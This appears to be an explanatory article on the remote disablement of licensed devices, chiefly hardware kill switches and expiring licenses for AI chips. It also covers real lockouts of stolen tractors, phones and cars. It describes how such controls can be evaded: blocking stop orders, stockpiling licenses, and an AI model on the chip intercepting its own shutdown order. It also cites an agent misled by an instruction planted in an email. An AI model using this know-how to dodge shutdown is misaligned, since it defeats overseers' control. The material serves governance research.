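# Remote disablement of certified devices: abuse of the off-switch, outages, and failing open or closed

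## Devices that need permission to run

Remote disablement means switching off a machine from a distance, either by sending it a message or by withholding something it needs. Manufacturers and lenders already do this to tractors, cars and phones. It also happens by accident when a server that many machines rely on goes down. Several AI safety proposals would extend this dependence to much more powerful equipment, such as AI chips, drones and DNA synthesizers, which would run only after a check that the intended action meets set rules.

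A proof-gated device has hardware that will not act until it has checked a proof, a signature or a license. A license is a signed permission to run for a set time or a set amount of work. The body whose signature or approval a device needs is its authority, and all the devices that depend on the same authority form a fleet. Because an authority can withhold permission, any scheme that includes one has an off-switch (a means of disabling a device remotely), even if its designers did not intend it.

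### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the two match. Signing does not hide the message. According to *digital signature*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, a valid signature establishes who signed the data and that nobody has altered it since, and it prevents the signer from later denying having signed it.

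A device cannot tell who owns a public key from the key alone. NIST's *certificate* entry defines a certificate as tying a public key to its owner under the signature of a trusted body, the certification authority. A certificate can also carry a validity period. If a manufacturer stores the authority's public key in a device at the factory, the device can then recognize every key the authority has certified.

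Sometimes an issuer has to revoke a certificate, which means withdrawing it early, because a thief has copied the private key or the owner has broken the rules. Issuers usually do this with a certificate revocation list, which NIST's *CRL* entry describes as the issuer's list of certificates withdrawn before their stated expiry. A device can check a signature or an expiry date offline, but it can learn of a revocation only by receiving an update. If it still has last month's list, it will accept a certificate that the issuer withdrew yesterday.

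A hypothetical DNA synthesizer might combine these checks when a laboratory submits a sequence with evidence that the order is permissible. The machine's secure processor would keep the pumps off until it had verified the signature on that evidence, confirmed by its own clock that the evidence was within its validity dates, checked that the signer was not on the latest revocation list, and confirmed that the order satisfied a stored rule.

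India has tried a similar but simpler scheme with drones. Inc42's *India's Digital Sky Drones Platform Goes Live For Startups, Drone-Makers* reported in August 2020 that companies could get clearance for drones that followed a "no permission, no take-off" rule. Each permission covered a time window and an area. The *NPNT Test SOP*, a test procedure from May 2021, required testers to verify the signature on a drone's flight logs and compare the recorded times and positions with what the permission allowed. A drone outside its limits had to log the breach at least once a second.

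### The provable-contracts proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a far more ambitious plan, to put proof checkers into the equipment that an AI would need to do harm. They assume an adversary who may be using an AI more capable than any human, and who will find any gap the defenders leave. Training AI models to behave well does not stop such an adversary, since people can run openly available models on any hardware they can get. The plan relies on proofs because no AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem.

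The plan builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In this approach, a program comes with a formal proof that running it will meet a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical actions. A provable contract is a formal rule, held in secure hardware, that checks an action for compliance before it happens. Provably compliant hardware is any physical device governed by such a contract, so a compliant GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) could run only code that meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose provable meta-contracts, which limit how anyone may create or change other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure for updates.

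In one example of how the plan would work, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and sends drones to spread the result. The group would face a safety check at each stage. Data center GPUs would not execute AI programs without safety certification, and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked this check. DNA synthesizers would not operate, and drones would not take off, without a proof of safety. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would be secured first, followed by GPUs and the factories and supply chains behind them.

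All this is conceivable only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the conference talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and a checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules of logic. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They have since cited versions of 350 and 708 lines, which are still short enough for one person to read. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, and people need to understand only the rule and the checker.

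Understanding the rule well enough to formalize it may be the harder part. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formal specification, but they argue that easier rules would already be very valuable, such as a proof that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. That answer is reasonable for cybersecurity but much less adequate for a DNA synthesizer, because whether a sequence is harmless depends on biology that nobody has formalized. For a long time, the best available evidence that a sequence is harmless would probably be the signature of an institution that had examined it. The proposal allows this, since a provable contract may check signatures as well as proofs, but the check would then rely on an authority that a pure proof could have made unnecessary.

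The idea is most developed in software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that book, pay and send documents on someone's behalf. A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, it derives the statement that needs proving, checks the agent's proof, and performs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's worked example, a travel agency's AI tries to book a partner hotel that has no qualifying rating, and later tries to send a client's passport to an address planted in an email. Both calls fail because they lack a valid proof, so the Airlock does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the planted instruction. The people involved still have to trust the checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of what each tool does in the world.

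Proposals for licensing chips often rely on metering AI computation on the chip itself. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip metering among those that still require research and development. Ansari cites one assessment that found no functional prototypes, and another that estimated development would take 18 months to 4 years, with 4 more years before such chips became widespread.

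### Where the authority comes in

The check can happen entirely inside the device. In the most detailed hardware design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a small guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and inspects everything that passes in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the design as a way for chip owners to show that they are following a rule without revealing their work to an inspector. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that hardware can also verify a license offline and needs contact only for renewal. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could keep a record of the proofs it has already checked, so that a familiar program would start without a new check.

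A device that checked only proofs, against a rule that never changed, could run for decades with no authority left to approve it. Hardly anyone proposes such a device, because rules need correcting. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. They would also let sets of rules expire, so that owners could not keep using an old one. Petrie and Aarne (2025) specify in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an update takes effect only if enough named stakeholders have authorized it. They also require accurate timekeeping, because a device with a wrong clock will apply expiry dates at the wrong time.

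Each of these features has a sound security reason behind it, but each also gives an outside party some control over whether the device keeps running. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can exert great power over the devices with very few resources, and that requiring a license for all use amounts to a remote off-switch.

### Two errors

A permission check can fail by letting a device run when it should not, or by stopping it when it should run. Nearly every design choice makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

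According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from the US road safety agency, an in-car detector of drunk drivers that was right 99.9 percent of the time could still make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. Some would keep sober people from driving normally, and others would fail to stop drunk people from driving. The agency knew of no technology that was claimed to come close to the accuracy needed. The errors would come from a small error rate over an enormous number of trips, without any remote authority being involved.

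Proof checking makes a device less likely to run when it should stop, but more likely to stop when it should run. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, though a badly written rule can still let the device run when it shouldn't. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could prove every step correct and still deliver a useless trip. Unnecessary stops become more likely because a harmless action is blocked if nobody has managed to prove it harmless. No general procedure can settle every statement that such a system might need proved, and a proof may come too late to be useful. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report completed tasks and rejected calls alongside violations, since a gate that rejected everything would otherwise count as a perfect defense.

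Relying on an authority creates more ways for both errors to happen. Someone who steals the authority's private key can license devices that should be off, and a bad device keeps running until its revocation arrives. An outage, a lapsed certificate or an official's wrong decision can also stop devices that should be working.

### Failing open and failing closed

Designers also have to decide in advance what a device does when it cannot reach the authority. The device fails open if it keeps running and fails closed if it stops. Door hardware has similar terms for what a lock does when it loses power.

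An electrically locked stairwell door is a common example of failing open. The 2024 International Building Code requires such doors to unlock when the lock loses power, so that people on the stairs can leave by another floor, according to iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012, since updated). The building's outside door usually fails closed, which keeps strangers out during a power cut but still lets people inside leave. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) reports that fail-closed locks are much more common where the lock controls only entry.

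Neither failing open nor failing closed is always safer. Building codes require stairway doors to fail open, while CWE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a standard catalog of software flaws, classes failing open as a weakness. A system can also fail open within limits. Shop card payments normally depend on a data connection, but since July 2026 most adult cardholders in Sweden have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during disruptions of up to seven days, under an agreement described in *Offline payments*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. It is harder to decide how a proof-gated device should behave when it loses contact with its authority, because an attacker may have cut off that contact.

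### Why a fleet is different from a locked door

When one device fails, people can use another, but devices that depend on the same authority can all fail at once. Suppose a thousand water pumps each fail on one day in a thousand, independently of one another. On an average day one pump is out, and the chance that all thousand are out on the same day is one in 10 to the power of 3,000. Now suppose the pumps never break down but all depend on one authority, which is unreachable on one day in a thousand, and that they fail closed without delay. The average loss is still one pump per day, but now all the pumps stop on the same day, leaving no water, and run normally on the other 999 days.

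A shared rule can disrupt many devices at once even when the authority is working perfectly. *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro's later restatement of the proposal, suggests that organizations such as NIST could write standard provable contracts for many users to share. This would save a great deal of effort and probably produce better rules than each manufacturer would write alone. But any mistake in a rule would be in every device that used it, and an update that wrongly forbade a normal operation would stop that operation everywhere. Shared expiry times create a similar risk. If every license in a fleet expires at midnight on the same date, a fault in the renewal system that evening could affect the whole fleet at once. Simultaneous expiry can also be used to stop a fleet deliberately. Tegmark and Omohundro list as one application AI hardware that needs a steady supply of expiring tokens, so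 that the issuer can shut it all down by halting the supply.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect networks of devices to be harder to attack than single devices, partly because a device that detects an intruder can warn the others. Such warnings help when the intruder starts with one device, but not against a fault in the authority, rule or clock that the devices share.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also includes a way to disable devices permanently. A device that detects tampering could erase its cryptographic keys or trigger fuses that destroy its circuits, to keep an attacker from taking over captured hardware. They acknowledge that this "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector", since an attacker who cannot control a device could still deprive its owner of it. The sensors they mention respond to temperature, pressure and acceleration, among other things, so an attacker might need only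 heat or a hard knock. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response in their design self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An attacker would then need physical access to the devices, whereas a destructive command that worked over the network could ruin a whole fleet at once.

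## How a device is switched off from a distance

Most remote disablement stops a device from working without damaging its hardware. An authority can send the device a command to stop, revoke a permission that the device checks against a list or an online service, or send a software update that removes a function. It can also issue licenses that expire and then decline to renew them.

| Route | What must reach the device | How fast it acts | If nothing arrives |
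|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | A genuine order to stop | Almost at once after delivery | The device keeps running |
| Revocation | A new revocation list, or an answer from an online service | At the next list update or online check | The device either trusts old information or refuses to run, depending on its settings |
| Software update | A signed new version, which the device or its owner must install | Hours to months, depending on who controls installation | The device keeps its old functions |
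| Expiring license | Nothing to make it stop; a fresh license to let it continue | When the current license runs out | The device stops |

Methods of switching off a device remotely differ most in what happens when the device receives no messages. A device that stops only when ordered to will keep running (it fails open), while a device with an expiring license will stop once the license runs out (it fails closed).

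### Stop orders

A stop order has to identify the devices it covers and carry a number that changes with every order, so that a device can reject a copy of an old one. The authority authenticates the message and sends it over a network. The device checks that the message is genuine and the number is new, then shuts down the parts it needs to work.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton senior thesis (Forzani, 2026), presents the design of a small GPU module that works this way. The module monitors data on its way to the GPU's memory for a 64-byte message. It checks the message with a secret key held on the chip, uses a counter to reject repeats, and then switches computation off or slows it down. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second at 1.4 billion cycles per second.

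Slowing a chip may be enough, without shutting it down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated NVIDIA's A100 data center GPU and restricted its fast on-chip memory. Making one part of that memory eight times slower to respond cut text generation speed by 80 percent but barely changed how fast the model processes a prompt. Across the restrictions they tested, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. They prefer slowing the chip to a full shutdown, which would also halt harmless work on the same chip and create a single point of failure.

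These times count only from when the order arrives. Delivery could take much longer, or never happen, and Ma and Forzani expect that both hostile people and the AI model on the chip may try to intercept or block the order. The device cannot distinguish a blocked order from no order, so it keeps running. Forzani tried to prevent blocking by hiding the order in ordinary-looking sentences, which the GPU can decode only by running them through a language model. But a statistical test could pick out the sentences, and decoding them left a recognizable pattern of activity on the chip.

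Because of the same weakness, an accidental outage does not disable devices. If the authority's servers go down for a month, every device keeps running, and the authority only loses the ability to stop them.

### Revocation

Suppose a DNA synthesizer accepts orders signed by an approved biosafety reviewer, and a thief steals the reviewer's private key. The authority adds the reviewer's certificate to its revocation list, and the synthesizer rejects signatures made with that key after its next scheduled download of the list. An authority can also revoke the synthesizer's own certificate. Other systems, such as a server that sends it work, then reject the synthesizer.

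If the synthesizer downloads a new list every 24 hours, the thief has up to a day to use the stolen key. An online status service can shorten this to seconds. Before each job, the machine sends the service the certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer on whether the certificate is still good. But every job then depends on the service being up.

The designer has to decide what the device does when no list or answer arrives. Most web browsers have accepted a website's certificate when the status service did not answer, because otherwise an outage at the service would have made many websites unreachable. As a result, an attacker who can block the answer can keep using a revoked certificate. A stricter device would refuse to run unless its list was less than a day old. It would in effect have a one-day license, because it would stop after a day without a new list.

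Revocation is more precise than the other methods when only a few permissions need to be cancelled. Those permissions go on a revocation list, and the rest stay valid without being reissued.

### Software updates

To remove a function with an update, the manufacturer writes, signs and publishes a version of the software without it. The device checks the signature and installs the new version. The owner might then try to reinstall the old version, which also has a valid signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the usual defense, a "ratchet" in the chip's permanent memory. It records the lowest version number the chip will accept, and that number can only increase.

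An update can take effect overnight on a phone that installs updates automatically. The owner of an AI chip in a private data center may have to install it themselves, and has good reason to wait if they expect to lose something by it. Petrie suggests that governments could require installation by law or make it a condition for easier approval of future chip purchases, and that the device's warranty could depend on it. The chip could then produce a signed report of its ratchet setting to prove the owner had complied. A chip that never receives the update keeps all its functions, unless it has a rule, like the one proposed for flexHEG, that blocks the chip when regular updates stop.

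Updates can also add an off-switch to a device after it has been sold. Petrie proposed updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, so that AI chips already sold would require licenses. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment up to a year. The work would probably be easier than developing the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. If an owner accepted the update, the chip would then fail closed.

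### Why AI-chip proposals rely on expiry

A stop order works only if the authority can reach the device, and the people an authority most wants to stop can often prevent that. Someone who has smuggled AI chips past export controls can put them in an unmarked building, keep them offline and shield them from radio signals. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that there is no reliable way to send an off signal to these chips. Revocation lists and updates have the same problem. Petrie therefore proposes a dead man's switch, a control that stops a machine unless someone continually acts to keep it running.

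When a chip's license expires, whoever has the chip must apply to the authority for a new one, so the authority doesn't need to find the chip or even know that it is missing. A smuggler who stays hidden loses the use of the chips when the last license runs out, and one who applies for more licenses has to lie to the authority about who owns the chips and where they are.

A chip can check a license offline, so expiry also works for data centers that keep their computers off outside networks for security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that such sites could receive new licenses by physical delivery. It also notes that an expired license could slow a chip instead of stopping it.

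The argument for expiry is much weaker for a chip in a known building, where an authority may be able to send inspectors or have the power cut. Petrie acknowledges that direct physical control of data centers is the most straightforward way to govern AI computing. Expiry is valuable for stolen or smuggled chips, and for chips whose owners have stopped cooperating. A designer can't know in advance which chips those will be, so every chip gets the license check, and owners who follow the rules also risk an outage.

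Someone has to decide to send a stop order and then sign it, but a fleet with expiring licenses will stop if the authority does nothing, whether the authority deliberately refused renewal or failed to do its job.

### Feeding permission to a chip

In *Crypto-fed Computation*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2022) proposed locking the cores of high-end GPUs so that they would need a steady supply of cryptographic keys to run at normal speed. Without new keys, the chip would slow to a small fraction of that speed or stop. Whoever supplied the keys could see how much computation each user was doing, limit it, or end it by withholding keys. The supplier could be a government agency or a company's own security team monitoring its researchers.

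Aguirre sketched several ways to switch off a chip remotely. In one, the chip has a digital wallet of tokens and must destroy some of them to do a given amount of work, so the controller keeps it running by depositing more. In another, the chip sends a signed request for a certain number of further computations to a separate piece of hardware, which may or may not return a signed approval.

Another scheme is simple enough to build into the circuits. The designer chooses a fixed text and a set of secret random numbers, combines the text with each number, and runs each combination through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The designer builds the list of results into the chip, and the controller keeps the secret numbers. When the controller releases a number, the chip repeats the calculation and unlocks a set amount of work if the result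 matches one on the list. Each number works only once, so the chip can never do more work than its list allows.

Aguirre thought slowing the chip might be better than stopping it, since processes could then continue without disruption, though they would not be very useful. He also noticed that a chip could request more keys than it needed and save them for later, a weakness he expected to be fairly easy to fix.

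Tegmark and Omohundro credit Aguirre with the idea, which they call a "crypto drip". Tokens could pass through several levels, with a regulator issuing them to an approved project and the project distributing them among its machines. These tokens are the basis of what they call an AI kill switch. Stockpiling them would not defeat the switch, because saved tokens become useless once they expire. They compare the kill switch to breeding dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that any that escape from the laboratory soon die.

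The "mortal AI" proposal puts the expiry date in the program instead. Compliant hardware with its own clock would not run the program after that date. This requires no contact with an authority, and everyone involved knows the date from the start. The date limits how long a dangerous program can run, but nobody can use it to stop the program early in an emergency.

### A license measured in clock cycles

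Petrie's firmware design shows in detail how a license could work on existing chips. It is a minimal version of offline licensing, which two earlier reports had outlined. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any such scheme into a license that sets an allowance, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that limits the chip once it has used up the allowance. The meter could track, for example, time, energy, arithmetic operations or data transfers to memory.

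Petrie chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace everything a chip does. All AI chips can count them, and they are closely related to how long the chip has been in use. Each license is a small file containing the chip's ID, the license's own ID and the number of cycles it allows. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days. The authority, in this case a regulator, signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

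When the chip starts up, it looks for an unused license in its memory. It checks that the license's device ID matches its own, the license ID is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a reasonable number, and the signature is valid. If all four checks pass, it records the license ID in secure memory, so that the owner can't reuse the license, and adds the allowance to its meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does not compute until the owner supplies one.

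The regulator would decide who got licenses, but Petrie suggests that chip manufacturers could distribute them from their existing servers, which could automate much of the process. For chips without a network connection, the owner could collect the device IDs, email them to the regulator and load the licenses that came back. Splitting the work this way would spare the regulator from running a large technical service, but renewals would depend on both the regulator and the manufacturer.

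The secure memory may limit how short the licenses can be. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in the same kind of one-way memory that holds the firmware ratchet, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare there. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one for each license, the licenses would have to last 18 days on average to cover five years, and the authority would need longer to stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of the allowance as an open research question, since smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals.

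### Thousands of switches on one chip

Firmware makes one decision for the whole chip, whereas Petrie's embedded design spreads the decision over as many as 10,000 small circuits called security blocks, so that defeating one would achieve very little. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Ansari considers the transistor budget tight once designers add the protections that smart cards and payment terminals need.

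To get a license, a block first generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a license for each nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation the block permits uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. A fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation, so the owner has to keep all the blocks supplied with licenses.

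The nonces are 128 bits long, so the chance of one ever repeating is negligible. A block can therefore reject old licenses without keeping a record of them, because each was made for a nonce that the block no longer uses. This avoids the firmware design's shortage of secure memory, but it also means that nobody can prepare a license before the block has generated the nonce for it.

The authority would also have to sign a great many licenses. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that is 20 billion licenses a day, or about 230,000 every second. Enough computers could sign that fast, but the authority would have to keep a large service running, and the chips would stop if the service did.

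### Restarts and stored licenses

In the embedded design, every block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to give people time to restore a broken connection or to send nonces and licenses by satellite or on storage devices. They have that time only if the power stays on. If a storm cuts a data center's connection to the authority while its chips have five days of allowance left, the chips can run for those five days. But if the storm also interrupts the power for a minute, the chips restart with no allowance and stay off until their new nonces reach the authority and the licenses come back. A routine reboot during an outage at the authority would have the same result.

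Restarts can also use up a limited lifetime supply of licenses. To guard against flaws in any one method, Petrie suggests putting several types of block on each chip. One type uses no random numbers. It makes a permanent mark in its memory for each license and has room for 2,000 marks. Daily licenses for five years would use 1,825, leaving 175 for restarts. Another type uses no cryptography and relies on a stored secret, part of which each license reveals. Petrie plans for about 100 licenses over five years, assuming monthly renewal and infrequent resets. Monthly renewal would use 60, leaving 40 for restarts, or eight a year. Since the chip needs all its blocks, the type with the smallest supply would set the chip's limit.

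The firmware design handles restarts much better. A chip loses the rest of its current license when it powers off, but it can restart with another license stored in its memory, without contacting anyone. Petrie recommends letting chips store several licenses so that they do not stop unnecessarily. With four unused week-long licenses, a chip could keep running through a month-long outage at the authority.

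The same four licenses would let the owner ignore the authority for a month. Petrie therefore lists license stockpiling as an attack, since owners could save up licenses and keep working after the authority had stopped approving new ones. The proposed remedy is to make chips prove that they have used their old licenses before they get new ones. That would also remove much of the reserve that protects an honest owner during an outage, because the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal. Petrie leaves it to the regulator to issue enough licenses to spare owners trouble but few enough that it could still halt the chips in an emergency.

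Measuring licenses in clock cycles makes stockpiling worse. These licenses have no end date, so a chip that sits in a warehouse for two years can still use any stored in its memory. The expiring tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro describe would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back. An end date also limits how long an owner can run the chip without a new license, and the limit is the same for honest and dishonest owners.

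### Prototypes and products

Ansari's April 2026 readiness ratings have four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari rated hardware off-switches, hardware-enforced licensing, and on-chip metering "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement got the same technical rating but was rated speculative politically, because many states would find it unacceptable for someone else to hold that power over their chips. Ansari also rated as speculative a requirement that several parties cryptographically approve a training run. Suspending a cloud customer's account was rated currently deployable. Cloud companies already do this, and it needs no special hardware because the company still has the chips.

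These ratings are more cautious than Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, but the two are compatible. Petrie's estimate was for a version that someone with the right equipment could defeat by tampering with the chip. Ansari rated remote license checks as near-term if they built on the security features of existing chips, and as requiring R&D if they had to withstand a determined government. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more conservative rating.

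Forzani's thesis came out six days after Ansari's paper and is a partial step toward a prototype. Forzani wrote the module in a hardware description language, which engineers can turn into a real circuit, and verified it on two open GPU designs. The module took up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Nobody has yet made it in silicon. It acts on a stop order, so it isn't a test of the licensing schemes. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani still described hardware enforcement as consisting largely of policy proposals.

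Work on locating chips is further along. NVIDIA has built software that estimates a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach the company's servers, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Customers install the software themselves, and it also monitors the condition and inventory of their chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel developed a way to recognize individual GPUs by their physical characteristics, with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Both monitoring tools could help an authority decide which licenses to withhold, but withholding them would require a separate mechanism.

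Companies already use licenses to restrict hardware for commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a chip. NVIDIA licenses software that lets virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share real hardware, use its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts with its GPU at full capability, but if it fails to get a license, performance declines over time, with the first restrictions after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, NVIDIA caps graphics at three frames per second and blocks CUDA, its system for general computing on GPUs, which much AI software needs.

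This product fails closed, but slowly. If the license server breaks down in the morning, a newly started machine keeps CUDA until the next day, and a machine that already has a license keeps the license until it shuts down. Such a long grace period would do little to stop someone who needed only a few hours of computing, but NVIDIA is protecting its revenue and can wait a day. The license check can also fail when nothing is wrong with the server, the network or the customer's right to a license. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page advises customers to check their system's date and time, because a machine with the wrong time may be unable to get a license.

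## Disabling devices on purpose: tractors, cars, trains and household goods

In early March 2022 Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine, and soldiers began looting Agrotek, a local John Deere dealer. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, describes how the soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, then everything else over the next few weeks. They stole 27 machines worth nearly $5 million in total, including combines worth $300,000 each. Some of the machines went only as far as a nearby village. Others traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters there, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

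Nearly all of this comes from one person in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for their safety, and most other outlets repeated CNN. The German broadcaster DW provides a partial second source. It found that the dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook, and that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, which made some of the stolen equipment, had commented that the machines were remotely locked. The comment supports the claim that a lock existed, but it is weak evidence that all 27 machines were locked. Reichenberger, in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that only some of the equipment was disabled, and got no answer from the major manufacturers before publication.

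The accounts also disagree on who used the lock. CNN did not say, and the car magazine The Drive noted that other reports didn't either. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credited the dealership, while Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the manufacturer. The difference matters because if only the manufacturer can stop a harvester, a few people at one company can disable every connected machine it has sold. If dealers can do it too, many more people have that power, and each dealer's staff and passwords become another way to get it.

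The technical explanation is also incomplete. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) traces the lock to VIN-locking, a car industry practice in which only authorized technicians have the codes needed to work on a vehicle's internal network. ("Bricking" a device means making it unusable.) VIN-locking would explain why the thieves could not easily repair the harvesters, but not how a stop order reached the machines. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so a machine that reports its position must also have a data connection, which could have carried the order. If so, thieves who disconnected the antenna in time might have kept a working harvester.

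According to CNN's contact, the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to get around the lock. They had some reason for hope, since American farmers had been buying cracked Ukrainian copies of John Deere's software for years to repair their own tractors. The thieves could also sell the harvesters for parts. The lock made the stolen goods worth less, but there is no sign that it prevented the theft or helped the dealer recover anything.

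### Activation locks and phone theft

A lock can deter theft only if thieves know about it. Phone theft is a better test of this than harvester theft, because phone thieves steal often and soon learn what they can sell.

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It links a phone to the owner's Apple account when the owner turns on the phone-finding feature. If a thief erases the phone, it has to contact Apple's servers before anyone can use it again, and the servers will not activate it without the account's password. An erased phone that cannot reach Apple stays unusable, so the lock fails closed.

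Officials reported that over the following year, thefts of iPhones fell by 25 percent in New York and 40 percent in San Francisco, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half. But other crime was falling too. New York's attorney general found that robberies of Apple products fell by 19 percent from the first five months of 2013 to the same months of 2014, while all robberies fell by 10 percent. Thefts of Apple products from a person, without force, fell by 29 percent, compared with 18 percent for all such thefts. If Apple products would otherwise have followed the general trend, the lock reduced robberies of them by about 10 percent and other thefts from a person by about 13 percent.

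Even these smaller figures probably overstate the benefit to the public. Over the same months, thefts of Samsung phones in New York rose by more than 40 percent, and for much of that time those phones had no comparable lock. Thieves may have noticed the lock and switched brands, though Samsung phones may also have become more common. California required such locks on new smartphones from July 2015, so thieves had fewer unprotected phones to switch to and researchers no longer had a good comparison group. Phone theft has since rebounded in at least one of the three cities. London's police counted about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, and thieves had found buyers abroad for whole phones and parts.

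Activation locks probably caused part of the early drop, but probably not most of it. They have an advantage over the tractor lock because the owner decides when to lock the phone and can unlock it with a password. The people most likely to be locked out by mistake are buyers of used phones whose previous owners forgot to sign out.

### One password and a hundred cars

Lenders want an off-switch for a different reason, which is to get borrowers to pay. Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars on credit and fitted them with a small box under the dashboard. If a customer fell behind on payments, an employee could use a website to make the box sound the horn or keep the car from starting. The box could not stop a car that was already running.

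In early 2010, customers who had paid on time found that their cars would not start, or that the horn was sounding in the middle of the night. Some missed work, some paid for a tow, and some disconnected the battery to silence the horn. That March, *Wired* reported that police had arrested a recently laid-off employee of the dealership. The dealership had closed the employee's account, but the employee had logged in with a colleague's password and gone through the customer list, disabling more than 100 cars. The trouble stopped when the dealership reset its passwords.

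The boxes in Austin worked as designed, each carrying out a command sent through the proper channel. Better cryptography between the website and the cars would have made no difference, because the weakness was in who could log in. The person responsible had no quarrel with the customers and seems to have wanted to hurt the dealership.

The writer Cory Doctorow made a similar argument about the Melitopol harvesters in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* (2022). He reasoned that if John Deere's technicians can disable any machine anywhere, so can anyone who hacks, bribes or blackmails a technician, including Russia's own hackers. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, was less worried. In *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns*, he called the ability to track and disable stolen machinery a benefit. He thought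 attackers would have to go farm by farm even after breaking into a manufacturer, which would be an inefficient way to damage a country's agriculture.

The Austin case counts against the second half of Fulton's argument. Working alone with a web page and a list of names, the former employee disabled more than 100 cars one at a time. An attacker could write a program to do the same to 100,000 tractors, unless the manufacturer limited how many machines one account could stop in a day. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to tractors. Attackers could also steal the authority's signing keys, and a government could order the keyholder to use them.

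### The Newag trains

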